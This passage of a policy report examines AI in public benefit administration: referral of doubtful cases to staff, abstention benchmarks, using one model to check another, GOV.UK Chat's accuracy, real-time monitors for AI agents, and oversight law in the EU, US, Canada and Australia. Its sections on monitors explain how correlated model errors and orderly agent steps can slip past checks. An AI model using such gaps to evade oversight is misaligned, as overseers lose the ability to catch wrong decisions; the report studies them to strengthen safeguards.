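Seck's system, Cognitive Core, splits the work into steps, such as finding evidence, checking rules and challenging its own draft decision. A final step determines whether the result can take effect. In one case the draft failed two rounds of challenge, so the system held it for a person. The two comparison systems, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, prompted a language model in standard ways and used the same documents.

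Seck reports that Cognitive Core sent all its wrong decisions to mandatory review, while ReAct let five through unflagged and Plan-and-Solve let six through. The case-by-case results show one more error for each system than Seck's totals do, with six for ReAct, seven for Plan-and-Solve and two for Cognitive Core, both of which it sent to review.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Cognitive Core sent six or seven of the 11 cases to mandatory review (the paper is inconsistent about one of them). Picking that many at random would have caught both errors 27% to 38% of the time. Only four or five cases went through without mandatory review, and even a system that got 45% of such cases wrong would get five in a row right about one time in 20. Seck doesn't mention any instruction that let the comparison systems refer a case, so they apparently had no way to flag their errors. Seck also chose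 the cases to expose weaknesses that Cognitive Core was designed to address, and acknowledges that 11 are too few for statistical confidence in the accuracy figures.

A referral rate this high would also overwhelm most agencies. The service with 10,000 cases a day would need about 680 reviewers if it referred six of every 11 cases.

The comparison systems made 13 wrong decisions, 11 of which overturned a refusal that should have been upheld at least in part or sent back to the insurer. In one case, both systems correctly found that the patient did not meet the criteria, then approved the treatment anyway. A model consistently biased towards one outcome makes the same kind of mistake in many cases, and in a benefit service the bias could be towards refusal.

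### Tests of confidence and abstention

Larger benchmarks give mixed results on whether a model's confidence identifies its errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. On school science questions, when only the 80% of answers with the highest confidence scores were kept, one model's error rate was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with a score based on the average likelihood of the words in its answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple likelihood score did better, at 37.5%. The best current models would make far fewer errors, but the pattern fits the concern about shared errors, since a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it when checking its answer.

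Passing doubtful cases to a larger model is cheaper than passing them to staff. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested this approach under a preregistered analysis plan. The researchers sent a small model's least confident answers to a larger one, but did not claim that the two models together did better than the small model alone. A rule trained to choose which answers to pass on showed no detectable advantage over choosing the least confident ones.

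A threshold is a rule that the operator applies after the model has answered. Developers can also train a model to choose "I don't know" as an answer, which *GLiDE* (2026) calls abstention and distinguishes from a threshold. An agency can use both. Models rarely abstain unprompted. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) put up to 7,355 questions about British government services to 11 models, which abstained on between 0% and 1.6% of them. These rates may be too high, because the software that counted abstentions wrongly flagged about one ordinary answer in 150.

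The questions all had answers on GOV.UK, so a model that knew the guidance had no reason to abstain. But some answers were very poor. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures agreement with the official guidance, ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of its answers scored very low. Majithia and colleagues did not let the models search GOV.UK, and a service that looks up the guidance first should do better.

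Sometimes an AI system should ask for more facts before deciding a case. An American worker dismissed for misconduct may be legally barred from unemployment benefit, but this can depend on how serious the conduct was, whether it was deliberate and what the employer's policy said. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) proposes a framework to stop AI systems from presuming such facts, and draws on the guide that Colorado's adjudicators use. Michigan's MiDAS system made a crude version of this mistake when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

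### Using one model to check another

An agency could run two models on every case and refer the ones where they disagree to staff. If each model gets 3% of 10,000 cases a day wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only about nine cases. Staff would see nearly all the errors but would have to review about 580 disagreements a day. If the models share half their errors, both are wrong in 150 cases, and staff would not see the cases where both give the same wrong answer.

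*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a large overlap in their errors, as in the earlier tests of shared errors. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula given earlier for correlated opinions, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Forecasting differs from applying a benefit rule, so the figures may not carry over exactly.

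Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors, and warned that this weakens the practice of using one model to judge another. GOV.UK Chat uses a language model to check each draft answer before the user sees it. The official record lists only one language model, so in the 2025 trial the same model apparently wrote and checked the answers. The check covers matters such as tone, quality and whether the answer strays into advice. It may work well for those, but it gives little protection when the model has misunderstood a rule. Comparing the answer with the text of the law, or with a fixed list of limits and dates, would be a more independent test.

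### What GOV.UK Chat has shown in use

GOV.UK Chat provides the best published figures from a real service. More than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions in two pilots, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and assessors rate 90% of its answers as accurate, up from an initial 76%. If both rates apply to the same set of 1,000 questions, about 790 get an accurate answer, 90 get an inaccurate one and 120 get none. Many of the inaccurate answers cover only part of the question, so fewer than 10% of its answers are plainly false.

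The 120 people without an answer aren't referred to staff, because GOV.UK Chat can't yet hand anyone over. Its results therefore can't show how well referring only doubtful cases would work. The team found that some people had gone unanswered because their questions were ambiguous, and changed the software to ask them what they meant. The team also runs automatic monitoring that flags possible problems for staff, as described in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

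By mid-May 2026, a few weeks after a quiet release, the service had handled more than 15,000 questions at the same level of performance as in the recent pilot (Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026)). All these results come from the team that built it. Dan Neidle, a tax expert outside the team, soon found an error. He asked whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare, and the chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. In fact, eligibility stops at £100,000. The reported answer expressed no doubt, so a confidence threshold might miss this kind of error. It isn't clear from one person's questions whether other parents got the same answer, but the team could check by searching the questions and answers it stores for 12 months.

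The minister responsible, Ian Murray, said the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The published pilot results don't support that claim, because they compare the chatbot with consumer AI assistants rather than with call-centre staff. Putting the same questions to the chatbot and to call-centre staff would test the claim.

### Watching agents while they act

An AI agent can wrongly stop a payment itself, whereas a wrong answer in a chat does harm only if someone relies on it. In its 2025 paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, proposes automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen. A monitor would halt the agent or alert a person when it detected something unusual.

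According to the proposal, how much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what its design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. A letter to Ana is easy to take back only until the agent sends it. Restoring a suspended payment is simple in principle, but the money may come too late for her rent. An agency could therefore let an agent read records and write drafts freely, and apply the strictest checks just before the agent sends a letter, changes a record or stops a payment.

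Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor can overwhelm operators or miss serious failures. If an agent takes 15 steps in each of 10,000 cases a day, and the monitor falsely flags one step in 1,000, staff receive 150 false alarms a day, almost half of what the 40 reviewers can handle. If it falsely flags one in 100, they receive 1,500. Monitoring only two hard-to-reverse steps per case would cut those numbers to 20 and 200.

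The proposal is based on experience in safety-critical industries and does not report a trial in a public service. Its checks run before, during and across the steps of an agent's work. A shared error can pass all of them, because an agent applying an outdated rule takes the same orderly steps as one applying the right rule.

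## What the rules require and what audits find

An agency may monitor its software, let staff stop it and keep a fallback because its managers think this is sensible or because the law requires it. To see what the law requires, suppose a service wrongly suspends 20,000 payments of $200 each and repays everyone a month later.

### Monitoring, intervention and fallback in four systems

The European Union's AI Act counts an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, cut, revoke or reclaim them. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to monitor it too, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers health,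 safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use of the system. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to override a result and halt the system in a safe state, for instance with a stop button.

The Act is vaguer about fallback arrangements. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and Article 27 requires public bodies to state beforehand what they will do if a risk materialises. Neither article requires an agency to keep staff who can do the work by hand. The Act doesn't define a safe state for a benefit, so an agency could halt the software and leave 20,000 people unpaid.

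None of these duties applies yet. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefit software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amendment did not roll back anything already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

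The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start monitoring such systems for harmful effects, train their operators and offer appeals. They must also provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food aid.

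Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019 and requires them to monitor outcomes on a schedule. It sorts systems into four impact levels, based largely on how serious and how reversible their effects are. Software can decide alone at the lower two levels, but at the top two a person must make the final decision and the department must have a contingency plan. Level II is for effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term. A one-month suspension of benefits that the department later repays could well be Level II, even if the same software could suspend benefits for 20,000 people at once.

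Australia has no general law of this kind. The Robodebt Royal Commission called for a legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions, and the government agreed to consider both, iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

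Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill that September. It would require agencies to disclose their automation, let people override high-risk decisions and offer a fast review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). A news report on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), describes government support as unlikely because ministers are developing their own safeguards.

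Australian law permits agencies to automate decisions, but that permission doesn't require them to monitor the results. OPC tells officials that a system making decisions under legislation needs express legal authority, and OAIC found 64 statutes that give it. A bill on disability support would go further and let computers make "evaluative determinations", which iTnews explains include exercising discretion.

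| | EU AI Act | US memorandum | Canadian Directive | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | High-risk duties start December 2027 | Agencies had to comply by April 2026 | In force | General framework still in preparation |
| Monitoring after launch | Provider and agency | Agency | Agency, on a schedule | Ombudsman's guidance |
| Person able to intervene | Override and stop | Oversight and intervention | Final decision at the top two levels | Varies by statute |
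| Fallback | Backup plans suggested | Fail-safe where practicable | Contingency plan at the top two levels | Ombudsman's guidance |
| Fixed rules covered | No | No | Yes, except plain calculations and criteria | Yes, in the guidance |
| Report of 20,000 wrong suspensions | Only for AI, and doubtful even then | No set threshold | No set threshold | No general duty |

### Would the 20,000 suspensions trigger a report?

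The EU AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the US OMB memorandum has a similar exclusion, so neither set of duties would apply to Robodebt's averaging. This is a large gap, since the Attorney-General's Department, which OAIC quotes, describes most federal automation in Australia as "relatively simple rules‑based systems".

Definitions can also make an agency sound more cautious than it is. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a regulator that declared it used no AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The declaration could still be true, because a fee calculator isn't AI.

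Data matching followed by a manual step is harder to classify. HMRC did not regard its manual Child Benefit suspensions as automated decision-making, but they would probably count as partially automated under Canada's guide. How the EU and American rules treated them would depend on whether the matching software was considered AI.

Suppose a learned model made the 20,000 suspensions after December 2027. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers must report a "serious incident", which means an event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One person's loss of $200 for a month doesn't obviously qualify, and the definition has no separate category for many small losses. If the model had mostly suspended foreign nationals,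 the fundamental rights category might apply. Some of the people affected might fall seriously ill after going without medicine, but someone would have to learn of the illness and connect it to the suspension.

The agency's duty under Article 26 to report a risk to fundamental rights is a more promising route because it doesn't require a serious incident. But an agency that saw the problem as a payment error might not think the duty applied.

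Even a clear reporting duty would apply only after the provider became aware of a serious incident. The provider normally then has up to 15 days to report it, so the deadline can speed up escalation but not detection. Faster escalation could still make a large difference. Australia's employment department, DEWR, made no public announcement when it paused its unlawful cancellations, and briefed the Commonwealth Ombudsman 146 days later. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have briefed it around the time of the pause, and asked all agencies to report suspected systemic errors quickly.

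Lawmakers could close the gap with a threshold based on the number of people affected, but that number alone wouldn't reflect how much each person lost. A threshold of 1,000 people would cover the 20,000 suspensions but miss the 964 affected job seekers in the DEWR case, each of whom lost four weeks of income. A threshold based on total weeks of lost payments would cover both cases.

Most other protections, such as the American right to a hearing, concern one decision at a time. Even if all 20,000 people used them, no one would have a duty to compare their cases.

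### A safeguard that stayed in draft

The 2022 Australian Act that gave staff a choice about cancelling job seekers' benefits also required a safeguard. The head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the framework still did not exist.

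DEWR had drafted a framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, DEWR postponed the work so that its rules would match the government-wide framework the Attorney-General's Department was developing. The Ombudsman understood the wish for consistency but pointed out that DEWR could have made a framework and revised it later. A parliamentary committee had also recommended in November 2023 that DEWR develop the framework.

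DEWR published a new draft of the framework for consultation on 31 August 2026 and aims for the framework to start in 2027, according to its *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*. That would be more than four and a half years after Parliament required it. DEWR also planned to restore paused penalties in stages from 26 October 2026 if its tests succeeded. The penalties for persistent failures were due back in the first quarter of 2027, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026* (2026), so they could return before the new framework starts.

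The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought that the safeguards in an earlier framework, properly developed, could have reduced the risk of the unlawful cancellations. One safeguard was that technological processes should undergo quality assurance, but DEWR could have argued that its existing tests, though flawed, met this. The Ombudsman's own guide is more specific, recommending testing from the legislation upwards, both after every change to the system and in a continuing cycle. DEWR would have needed the continuing cycle, because nobody had changed the system and so no change would have triggered a test.

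The new draft sets out principles, and DEWR plans to support it with a public monitoring register that it will update once a year. These updates may help Parliament check whether DEWR follows the principles, but they are far too slow to warn anyone about a faulty payment run.

### What auditors could see on paper

In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 Australian agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed, in the information they must publish, that they automate decisions. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

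The review was meant to measure what the public can find out. OAIC did not ask the agencies what they used, and it noted that an agency with the authority to automate may not be using that authority. For 17 of the 23 agencies, neither the required information nor outside sources showed any use of automation. Some of the 17 may have had nothing to disclose, and an agency without a published policy may have an internal one.

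Disclosure does not prove good practice either. IDM names the four agencies that disclosed their use, including the health department. A year later, the Ombudsman found that this department had administered its aged care algorithm unreasonably.

A Dutch study examined what a more detailed disclosure leaves out. Dutch municipalities publish registers of the algorithms they use, and one city's register lists 18, including Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola's entry describes the data, the laws behind the rules, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure, and records the city's two impact assessments. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map how the tool works in practice. They used a method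 from industrial safety for tracing who can act on a process and what feedback reaches them.

The participants identified hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone, such as deteriorating performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. Eight people discussing one tool can show that such hazards are plausible, but not how often they cause harm. De Troya and colleagues also cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues still see some value in compiling a register, which earlier research they quote calls a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because it makes officials take stock of their algorithms and the risks.

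The cancellations in Australia show how little an auditor may learn by asking only whether an agency has quality controls. Both Services Australia and DEWR had them. Services Australia told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about its risk framework, a team that investigates serious harm to customers, and a system for checking that decisions have a legal basis. The risk framework was too general to test the software, and the team and the checking system were unlikely to find the error because everyone assumed that the cancellations were lawful. Services Australia also had to give DEWR case studies of its penalty decisions, but only on request.

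The consultancy Deloitte examined the computer system itself and concluded in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions, and that the system's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. An auditor can get similar evidence about other systems by running invented claims with known answers through them. The auditor could also test the power to intervene by asking the duty officer to hold a batch of test cases and timing how long it takes. A policy document can show that someone has the authority to stop the service, but not that this person knows how or would dare to.

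### Oversight of the whole system

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make the recommendations that best fit shared errors, in a guide that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, published with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub in September 2025. They want agencies to oversee the whole system as well as individual decisions. If software regularly underestimates the care that people with cerebral palsy need, for instance, senior staff should correct the software instead of expecting caseworkers to override it each time.

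They recommend dashboards that show sudden surges, such as many notices about the same issue. If overrides suddenly drop, senior staff should find out why. Agencies should also have technical advisers independent of the supplier, publish information about errors, and give formal powers, at least to obtain information, to claimants or a body they can join.

Under the guide, staff should be able to fall back efficiently on a process run entirely by people. If oversight falls behind and delays decisions, the guide suggests that agencies consider presuming that people qualify. This would protect new applicants, but agencies would have to accept some payments to people who don't qualify.

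The guide draws on earlier research and a workshop with officials, advocates, experts and benefit recipients, not on trials of its recommendations. It acknowledges that research has not established which forms of oversight work best in benefits programs. It gives no thresholds for a surge or a drop, so an agency would have to set them from its own data, for example with a control chart.

### The cost of more duties

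Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the efficiency agencies hope for. EU lawmakers took such costs into account when they amended the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendments as an attempt to simplify the law, reduce its burden and deal with problems in implementing it.

Slowing automation down can hurt claimants too. If a law had required staff to approve each of the 2.45 million automatic Medicaid renewals of September 2023, at ten minutes each, the work would have taken about 408,000 hours, which is a month's work for roughly 2,700 full-time staff. Without those staff, many eligible people might have had to wait or fill in forms, and some would have lost their coverage. This is a good reason to require human approval only for adverse decisions, but it isn't a reason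 to avoid checking a random sample of renewals.

New duties can also produce documents without changing what staff do. Green's criticism of human oversight applies to impact assessments too, because a signed assessment can make a faulty system look safe. The Digital Protections Framework shows that officials may also delay a modest safeguard while they wait for a more comprehensive one.

However, some duties take far more work than others. Reporting a suspected shared error within 15 days takes no work until one occurs, and re-deciding 50 cases a week would take about one reviewer at the rate of eight a day given earlier. A full impact assessment for every fee calculator would take much more work and might reveal very little.
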